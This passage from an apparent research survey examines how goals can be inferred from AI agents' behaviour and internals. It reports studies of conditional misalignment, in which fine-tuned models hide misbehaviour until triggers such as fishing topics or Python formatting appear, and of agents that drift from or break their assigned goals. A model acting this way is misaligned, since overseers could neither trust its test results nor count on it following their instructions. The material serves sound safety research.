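Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest pair, fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

1. Anyone who has a pair can produce the policy by applying $p$ to $R$. This takes a very short program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
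2. Anyone who has the policy can build the three pairs above with a very short program, such as "reward 1 for whatever move the policy makes, and 0 otherwise".
3. The three pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits.
4. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function of any pair gives a pair that fits equally well, is about equally complex, and has the opposite goal.

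They also conjecture that the pair a sensible person would choose for a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this without proving it, and it might not hold for a trained network. If a network really consists of a compact search and a compact goal, that pair is itself one of the shortest descriptions of the policy, so simplicity can't separate the right answer from the degenerate ones.

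The argument assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the right pair a one-symbol name, but they would already have to know which pair is right. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the reflex runs as quickly as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then build other pairs that split the complexity between the two.

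Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about planners or goals that no observation can supply. People evidently share some, since they often agree about what others want. The models of the mouse make one such assumption, that the agent is near-optimal. Training gives this some support, because a network that scored well can earn the reward, at least in training. But the rational and anti-rational pairs earn identical scores, so the scores can't distinguish them. For a network, the two may differ only in their labels, since picking the highest number from a list amounts to the same computation as reversing every sign and picking the lowest.

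### Scoring behaviour against a goal

Two groups have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is by fixing a family of planners in advance and testing how well it predicts the system's behaviour.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a *device*, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. A falling stone is best described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in the go program AlphaGo is best described as an agent, because a mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. A thermostat is on the boundary, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues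 give the two descriptions equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is after observing the system.

Their formulas become simple for a mouse with two moves. Suppose the mouse faces ten trials, with the cheese on the left in five and on the right in five, and can smell which side it is on. A device has a separate unknown tendency to go left for each smell. An agent has a single unknown probability of making the best move for its goal. If all values of an unknown probability are equally likely beforehand, the likelihood of a particular sequence of $n$ choices, $k$ of which go one way, is

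$$L(n,k)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in four of the five trials on each side. If cheese is its goal, it made the best move eight times out of ten, so the agent likelihood is $L(10,8)=1/495$. The device likelihood is $L(5,4)^2=1/900$. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 900/1395, or about 65%. The agent description does better because it uses one number for both sides.

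In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well the hypothesis "it optimises $U$" predicts a system's decisions. For each level of expected utility an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, to cover every degree of competence while assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, these policies choose move $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(d)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly utility governs the choice. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the agent's actual decisions, minus the average log-probability under random guessing.

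Let $U$ be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is $\beta=\ln 2$, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

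Applying both measures to three mice shows how far the results depend on the goals under consideration.

| Mouse, over ten trials | Probability of an agent (goal list: cheese) | Probability of an agent (goal list: cheese, left) | Maximum-entropy score for cheese | Maximum-entropy score for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 77% | 62% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese four times in five on each side | 65% | 52% | 0.19 | 0 |
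| Always goes left | 1% | 62% | 0 | 0.69 |

The observer will classify the left-going mouse as almost certainly a device until they consider "left" as a possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the target is the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would teach us little. This case is the pair with reward 1 for whatever the policy does, and a sensible choice of targets excludes it.

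Both measures also fail to distinguish the anti-rational pair. A mouse that runs away from the cheese four times in five gets the same 65% and 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note this property of their score and describe a fix that makes it negative when a policy does worse than chance. An observer using the agents-and-devices method could likewise exclude agents that usually choose the worse move. Each change is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

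Langosco and colleagues use the agents-and-devices comparison to decide whether an agent that earns little reward is still pursuing some goal. They tested the method on paths in a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to paths that led to the true goal or to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. These results are as intended, but a simple rule generated each kind of path, so they are little evidence of how the method would handle the less tidy behaviour of trained networks. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose, that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems of several agents do not fit the scheme naturally.

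MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures prediction only in the situations the agent meets, so it can't separate the intended goal from a proxy that fits those situations equally well.

### Odd mazes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue, partly on technical grounds, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They use variations on the example of a mouse and its cheese to support this.

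In a maze with no cheese, every strategy is an equally good way of pursuing cheese, including wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent counts as directed towards whatever it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This seems to misread the scale. A zero means that the maze offers no evidence of a goal, so testing whether the mouse wants cheese requires a maze that contains some. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness.

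Replacing the mouse with a stone changes little. The stone has only one option, so its highest possible score is $\ln 1=0$.

Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure what happens when a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the zero-influence theorem may or may not apply, depending on how one draws the causal graph. But the definition alone gives a score of zero again, because every policy has the same expected utility and the most random policy that achieves it is pure guessing. The score changes only if the observer also counts the mouse's route as part of the goal.

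A more serious worry is that a system may fail to reach a goal either because it doesn't pursue it or because it can't. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that addresses this by estimating a model's abilities in controlled tests, then comparing the model's behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

The case of the two mice is harder to repair. Both smell the same cheese, and each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so the causal graph contains a loop. If they are competing, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the second mouse needs a model of the first, whose behaviour may in turn depend on a model of the second. Game-theoretic methods can resolve such loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If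 the second mouse's policy is fixed, the observer can avoid this computation by treating that mouse as part of the first mouse's environment and applying either measure as before. This doesn't work when each agent keeps adapting to the other, as language-model agents may when they deal with people or with one another.

#### How fine-grained a goal is

The objection to the idea of a goal itself is about how specific a goal is. Does a mouse going after a piece of cheese want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would cream cheese satisfy it, or legal ownership of the cheese? Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how to distinguish a system directed towards a state that meets $n$ conditions from one directed towards a state that meets those $n$ and one more.

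Experiments can sometimes distinguish between goals that fit an agent's training equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. "Reach something yellow" therefore describes this agent better than "reach a line", although both fitted its training perfectly.

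Behaviour may also fit a narrower goal than the one the designer intended. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small grid world from one square to as many as four, and scored the optimal policies for each version. As the target grew, the score for the true reward function fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the optimal policies headed for the nearest target squares, so they still scored highly for a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

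Each test settles one distinction, and there are always more to test. For many of them, the network may have no settled disposition. A mouse that has never encountered two kinds of cheese might choose between them by smell, by position or by accident, and might choose differently tomorrow. In that case there is no finer-grained goal to identify, however long one watches. The formal models exclude this possibility because they define a goal as a function over all states, which gives a definite value even to cheeses the mouse has never encountered.

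### The goal as whatever predicts best

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism, which offers a reply to much of this. On his view, ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does, and there is no further fact about whether the left-going mouse is rational, anti-rational or acting on reflex. The three pairs predict the same behaviour, so the observer may use whichever is most convenient. Questions about the mouse's taste in cheese likewise matter only where different answers predict different behaviour.

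Orseau and colleagues accept that this makes agency relative to the observer, since it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of explanation. Rajcic and Søgaard treat this as an objection, arguing that if goals are only predictive devices, a score describes how well a model fits a system and reveals no underlying property of the system. They accept goals as a useful heuristic, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods only where they are suitable.

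The concession matters less than it may seem to. Once two observers agree on a list of candidate models and a set of situations, which model predicts best is a matter of fact that either can check. That is objective enough for predicting a network's behaviour.

But instrumentalism gives no reason to prefer the intended goal to a proxy that has predicted behaviour equally well so far, and their predictions may differ only once the system is in use. Telling them apart sooner requires either a situation where they predict different behaviour or evidence that doesn't come from behaviour.

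### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what internal evidence could add. Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Her call fits both motives. Someone who could read her algorithm might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. This would distinguish the two motives only if the variable that looks like a chance of winning really is one. Neural networks don't come with labelled variables, so someone has to establish what each internal quantity stands for.

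Langosco and colleagues ran the CoinRun network's value head, the output that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a passable end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, although the agent ran on through it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the value estimate would have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

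#### A language model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural and internal evidence. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square one move at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, so it had nothing to remember or explore. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each.

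The model's moves became less accurate as the task got harder. On average, 97.3% were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. The average also fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

Judging by behaviour alone, a wrong move could mean that the model pursued the goal weakly or that it misread the grid. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these by recovering the model's internal representation of the grid. They recorded its activity just before it began to reason and trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to use that activity and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as wall, open floor, agent or goal. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time at its best, on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe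 was right only 39.1% of the time. The recovered maps placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but lost much of the detail of the walls.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best move on each recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the map. They conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this method measures part of the planner, its beliefs, that other methods have to assume. This is the right kind of evidence for distinguishing an agent that seeks the cheese with a bad map from one that seeks the corner.

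The evidence has weak points. In full mazes, where a third of the moves were wrong, only 37.4% of the wrong moves were optimal on the recovered map. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the recovered map, with an average of 87% optimal against 82.5%. This would be odd if the model used the recovered map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the method loses information by reducing each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the recovered maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so some of that improvement was to be expected.

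#### Plans

The same study looked for plans by using a second decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The decoder predicted all ten at once, because predicting them one by one would have let it infer later moves from earlier ones. The best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned and 41.5% from activity recorded before, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity before reasoning gave better predictions, with all five moves right in 7.3% of cases.

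Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activity does contain some information about a route. But that baseline makes the decoder look better than it should, because routes through a grid often repeat a move, and even a crude guesser could use that to do better than chance. Higher-capacity decoders did not do consistently better, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the decoders were reading routes from the activity and not solving the grids themselves. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the layout as a whole and towards the next move. Consistent with this, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after.

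Arghal and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Lindsey and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues as evidence that language models select later outputs before they generate the words in between. They also cite Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues, who observed similar planning in other kinds of network.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can recover information that the network never uses. The standard check is to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This altered the model's choice of moves only when they made the replacement in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the kind of position from which they had read the maps,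 had no effect. They leave the causal link between the maps and the moves as an open problem. Such a link is possible, since Li and colleagues (2023) found that a network trained to predict Othello moves had developed a representation of the board that influenced its predictions.

The gap between the linear probe's 39.1% and the more powerful probe's 75.7% means either that the network stores its map in a form that a linear probe can't read, or that the more powerful probe partly constructs the map itself from scattered cues. The whole grid was also in the prompt, so one would expect to find traces of it in the network whatever the network's goal.

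Failed probes are also hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because the classifier used raw weights rather than activity, the two tasks were simple sorting problems, and they concede that the classifier may be at fault.

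Their other arguments are better. A network may pursue cheese while representing only "something yellow", so its goal is *cheese* partly because of its surroundings. They also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found cells in the brains of real mice that track progress through the steps of a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A probe trained to find a represented outcome could miss the goal of a network that worked this way, even though the network's behaviour would look thoroughly goal-directed.

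A goal that a probe finds in a language model may also come from the prompt rather than from training. In the grid worlds, the "goal" was a square that the prompt told the model to reach. Recovering its position shows that the model kept track of its instructions, but not what training had taught it to pursue. Arghal and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training with a purely behavioural experiment. They placed a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They conjecture that training had associated keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction did not always suppress the association. The probes can't confirm this, because Arghal and colleagues trained them on grids without keys.

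## Goals that depend on context

The language model in the grid worlds of Arghal and colleagues tries to reach whichever square is named in its prompt. Its goal is *context-dependent*, meaning that the same model, given the same kind of task, pursues different goals under different instructions, settings or apparent roles.

A goal depends on context only if it varies systematically with the context. Suppose a coloured lamp hangs over the mouse's maze. A mouse that goes to the cheese whenever the lamp is green and to the corner whenever it is red has a context-dependent goal. A mouse that chooses between them at random under either colour is inconsistent, and an observer can tell the two apart by running several trials under each colour. A language model's context is everything it receives at run time, including the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions, given before the conversation),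 the user's messages, any documents, and the record of the model's own earlier actions.

A *prompted goal* comes from the context and lasts only as long as that context does. A *standing disposition* comes from training and can shape behaviour even when no instruction mentions it. Following instructions is itself a standing disposition, and an agent that has it takes on a new goal with each new prompt. Observing such an agent in one deployment therefore reveals only the goal it has there. An observer needs to identify a map from each context to the goal the agent pursues in it.

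### Adding the context to the state

The formal models allow such an agent. If the goal depends on the context $c$, we can treat $c$ as part of the state and write a single reward function $R(s,c)$. For the mouse with two lamps, $R(s,c)$ is 1 if the mouse is at the cheese and the lamp is green, 1 if it is at the corner and the lamp is red, and 0 otherwise. The definitions and theorems still apply, because a level can include the colour of the lamp just as it includes the walls. This is a good reply to the objection that context-dependence refutes the models, but adding $c$ greatly increases the number of goals that fit the training record.

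Suppose the lamp has ten colours and the mouse may seek either the cheese or the corner under each. Four colours appear in training, and the cheese is away from the corner often enough to show that the mouse seeks cheese under all four. If the goal had to be the same under every colour, one of those four would have been enough to identify it. If the goal may vary, each of the six unseen colours leaves two possibilities, so $2^6=64$ maps from colour to goal fit the training record perfectly. With $k$ possible goals and $n$ contexts, of which $m$ appear in training, the number of maps is $k^{\,n-m}$, and more training in the same $m$ contexts does not reduce it.

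If the 64 maps are equally probable, the mouse has only a 1 in 64 chance of seeking cheese under all ten lamps. An observer should expect it to seek the corner under three of the six new colours, however well it behaved before. Few people would predict this of a real mouse, because they assume that a lamp's colour has little effect on whether a mouse wants cheese. Their prediction depends entirely on this assumption about how goals carry over from one context to another. A weaker assumption also helps. If the goal can depend only on whether the colour is warm or cool, then training on four colours that include both kinds leaves one possible map, while training on four warm colours leaves two.

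For an agent that follows instructions, the right map may be as simple as "pursue whatever goal the prompt names", which covers an unlimited number of contexts. However, this rule doesn't specify what to do when the prompt names no goal or names two that conflict, and someone still has to check that the network learned it without exceptions. The worst-case training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues could in principle find the exceptions, since the adversary could choose the lamp as well as the walls. For a language model, though, the adversary would have to search the space of possible texts.

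### Misbehaviour that returns in certain contexts

How trained networks fill in the unseen contexts is an empirical question. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied it in language models that had undergone *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as slipping security holes into code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies:

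- mixing the bad examples with harmless ones;
- fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards;
- *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the bad training examples that requests or excuses the behaviour, and then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, and another model judges the answers. All three remedies greatly reduced misaligned answers on this test, often to zero. The misbehaviour returned when Dubiński and colleagues altered the prompts to resemble the training data.

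| Model and training | Rate in the usual test | Context that brought the behaviour back | Rate in that context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among harmless recipes | 0% | Questions with a fishing or seafood theme | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code among harmless chat | Below 0.4% | Instruction to write the answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
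| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | The same instruction | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near 0% | The same instruction | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | Question framed as preparation for a class | 7.1% |

The recipe experiment most resembles the mouse and its lamps. The fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, while the recipes for other dishes were safe. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. The only bad conduct in its training was in recipes, so it had connected the sea with bad conduct in general. The split was less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to generic questions,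 but an appendix shows that it gave some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

With insecure code, the misalignment rate under the Python instruction rose with the proportion of bad examples, reaching 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The usual test barely detected the difference. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate proportion and then fell, which simple dilution cannot explain. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer, showed the same overall pattern. When Dubiński and colleagues replaced the insecure code with bad security advice, a request to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to trigger the misbehaviour.

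The evidence on later harmless training is weaker. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, and about ten of the 2,400 answers (0.41%) still showed the misbehaviour, mostly in response to two of the questions. The harmless training had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, though GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also retained some of it in code-like contexts.

#### Why harmless training leaves the condition in place

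Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts the model's behaviour everywhere and also ties bad behaviour to features of the training context. A toy calculation shows how later training could undo the first change and spare the second. Let $p$ be the probability of a misaligned answer, and let

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+u\,c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the prompt looks like code and 0 otherwise. A bad code example raises both $b$ and $u$. A harmless chat example lowers $b$ but leaves $u$ alone, because $u$ is multiplied by zero.

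In the original study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in ordinary contexts and 65% in code-like ones. These rates correspond to odds of 0.25 and 1.86, so a code-like context multiplied the odds by about 7.4. If harmless chat changes only $b$, this factor should persist however low the ordinary rate falls. After the 10,000 harmless conversations, Dubiński and colleagues found a rate in the coding context about ten times the ordinary one. With so few misaligned answers, the two numbers may be close by chance, and a real network has billions of parameters that contexts share in complicated ways. But the calculation explains how a model can start to pass the usual test while its behaviour depends on context as much as before.

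#### Triggers that are hard to guess

The contexts that triggered misalignment were least predictable after inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under innocuous system prompts, including a request for a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor one fine-tuned on secure code did this.

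In another experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question included a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to such questions. Inoculating them by training under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but restoring that prompt raised it to nearly 100%. A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models, but the same prompt raised it to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so this result is weaker evidence about inoculation. With a different inoculation prompt, only that prompt and close paraphrases brought the persona back.

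Similarity of meaning therefore does not determine which contexts share a goal. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity of wording is also an incomplete guide, and that a prompt is more likely to revive the behaviour if it puts the network into an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produces. Such a rule would eliminate many of the 64 maps, since contexts that produce similar internal states would share a goal. But to apply it, developers need access to the network's activity and need to know which training context to compare against. Developers who don't know that their data contained poisonous fish recipes have little reason to ask the network about fishing trips.

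Other training choices weakened the effect. After GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had produced itself under the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it saw that prompt again, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included the written reasoning behind each answer and 18.4% when it did not. Learning from its own answers did not help a third model, Qwen3-32B.

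All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, so they don't establish how common the effect is in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues do cite one large reinforcement learning case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it survived on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* similarly concludes from seven inoculation set-ups that researchers can misread how training generalises if they don't control for differences between training and test contexts.

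Most of these tests score a model's answers to questions. They show clearly that behavior depends on context, but an offensive remark is poor evidence that a model is pursuing a goal. Experiments in which an agent has to invest money over many steps come closer to testing for goals in the ordinary sense.

### Goals that drift during a task

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as a task goes on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes it from a gradual loss of accuracy, because a drifting agent may competently pursue the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, designed a test in which a language model manages a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles push the model towards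 a conflicting one, such as reducing carbon emissions, without directly telling it to change its goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models. Their drift score at each step is

$$GD=0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{system}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the system prompt's goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Money left idle counts as half wrong.

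Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero goal drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash generally drifted further, although they had drifted very little or not at all on their own. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting often identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All of these tests continued the same recorded run, so features specific to that run may have affected the results.

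The weights of these models do not change during the task, so drift need not mean that the map from contexts to goals has changed. The context changes, and the agent writes much of it. If the state includes the history, a 30-step task with two options at each step has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible states. No training process could check the goal in every one, and an early mistake leads the agent into histories that its training may hardly have covered.

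Arike and colleagues tested which part of the agent's history matters. In a variant of their test, the agent first pursues a temporary goal and then has to return to its main one. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this reading were not statistically significant. Consistent with this reading, Menon and colleagues later had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of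 Sonnet usually switched.

Some of the measured drift may be misunderstanding. Several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only after Menon and colleagues made its prompt more explicit about using the entire budget. In a second simulation, where the agent only had to sort emergency-room patients by insurance status, most models recovered from an inherited drift. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the particular failures are a poor guide to current agents.

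#### When the prompt opposes a standing disposition

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that set the prompt against what training seems to have left in the model. Coding agents worked through twelve requests under a rule in their system prompt, while comments in the code contained arguments for breaking it. When the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments gave security reasons for breaking it, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. It broke the rule far less when the rule required the check and the comments gave speed as the reason to skip it.

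A standing preference for security would explain this asymmetry, but its effect depended on the context. In a similar test with privacy in place of security, GPT-5 mini never violated its rule without the comments and almost always did with them. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, erred in the other direction and exported personal data that its rule protected. Saebo and colleagues chose rules that a careful engineer might refuse to follow, so some violations may be what the developers would have wanted. Their results still show that a disposition the prompt never mentions can override a prompted goal.

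### Shard theory and the case for merger

In shard theory, learning from reward normally produces context-dependent values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the proposal, which Alex Turner, then working at the research centre, put forward with Quintin Pope. It describes values as *shards*, which are influences on decisions that past reinforcement built and that particular contexts activate. In Turner and Pope's example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Similar situations later prompt similar thoughts, and the person has the beginnings of a shard that values friendship.

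Pope and Turner wrote about humans, but *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends their idea to artificial agents. It aims to explain how the pattern of reinforcement determines the values an agent learns. A mouse rewarded for reaching cheese under green lamps and the corner under red lamps would acquire two shards. Under an amber lamp, both might be partly active, and the mouse's route would depend on their relative strength.

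This would supply part of what $R(s,c)$ lacks, because an agent's training history would predict how it generalises to unseen contexts. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit the prediction, since misbehaviour usually returned in contexts like those of training, but they are not specific evidence for shards. The calculation with $b$ and $u$ gives the same result for any learner that can make its behaviour depend on a feature of the context, and it involves nothing that resembles a value.

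The main objection is that capable agents may not keep separate goals for separate contexts. In a discussion titled *shard theory is it true for humans*, one commenter accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learners but wonders whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals. One reason to expect this is that agents whose goals change with context waste resources. Suppose that under the green lamp the mouse will give up a crumb to exchange a place in the corner for a piece of cheese, and that under the red lamp it will give up a crumb to change back. After each pair of lamps it has what it started with, less two crumbs. Training that rewards the crumbs left at the end would favour a mouse that stopped trading. A mouse that could foresee the next lamp might stop without further training. Its two preferences would then act like one goal, with a fixed exchange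 rate between corner and cheese.

The argument requires that each episode include both lamps and that the mouse keep what it has when the lamp changes. If each training episode takes place under a single lamp, the mouse never loses crumbs in this way, and the reward does not favour merger. Long tasks that combine many kinds of work would therefore favour merger more than short, separate conversations do.

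One test of whether an agent's goals have merged into one is whether its trade-offs in some contexts predict its trade-offs in others. This is more useful than asking whether a single reward function fits its behaviour, because a defender of the formal models can describe even the divided mouse as maximising a single $R(s,c)$ that values the corner more under red light.

By this standard the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 generally favored security and privacy, which suggests some ordering of values that holds across tasks. Menon and colleagues found that how a model resolved one conflict was a poor predictor of how it would resolve another. When the system prompt and a user's message named contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family, but it readily inherited drift. The Gemini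 models followed the user, although they switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. Reasoning before acting made models steadier in several tests, but not all.

These comparisons are between different companies' products, so they can't separate the effects of capability from those of training. They also mostly concern prompted goals, and Arike and colleagues warn that goals acquired in training may behave differently. A direct test of merger would train one group of agents in episodes that each stay under a single lamp and another group in episodes that move between lamps. If the argument is right, an agent's trade-offs under one lamp should be a better predictor of its trade-offs under another in the second group, and this difference between the groups should grow as the agents become more capable.

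## Behaviour that no single goal explains

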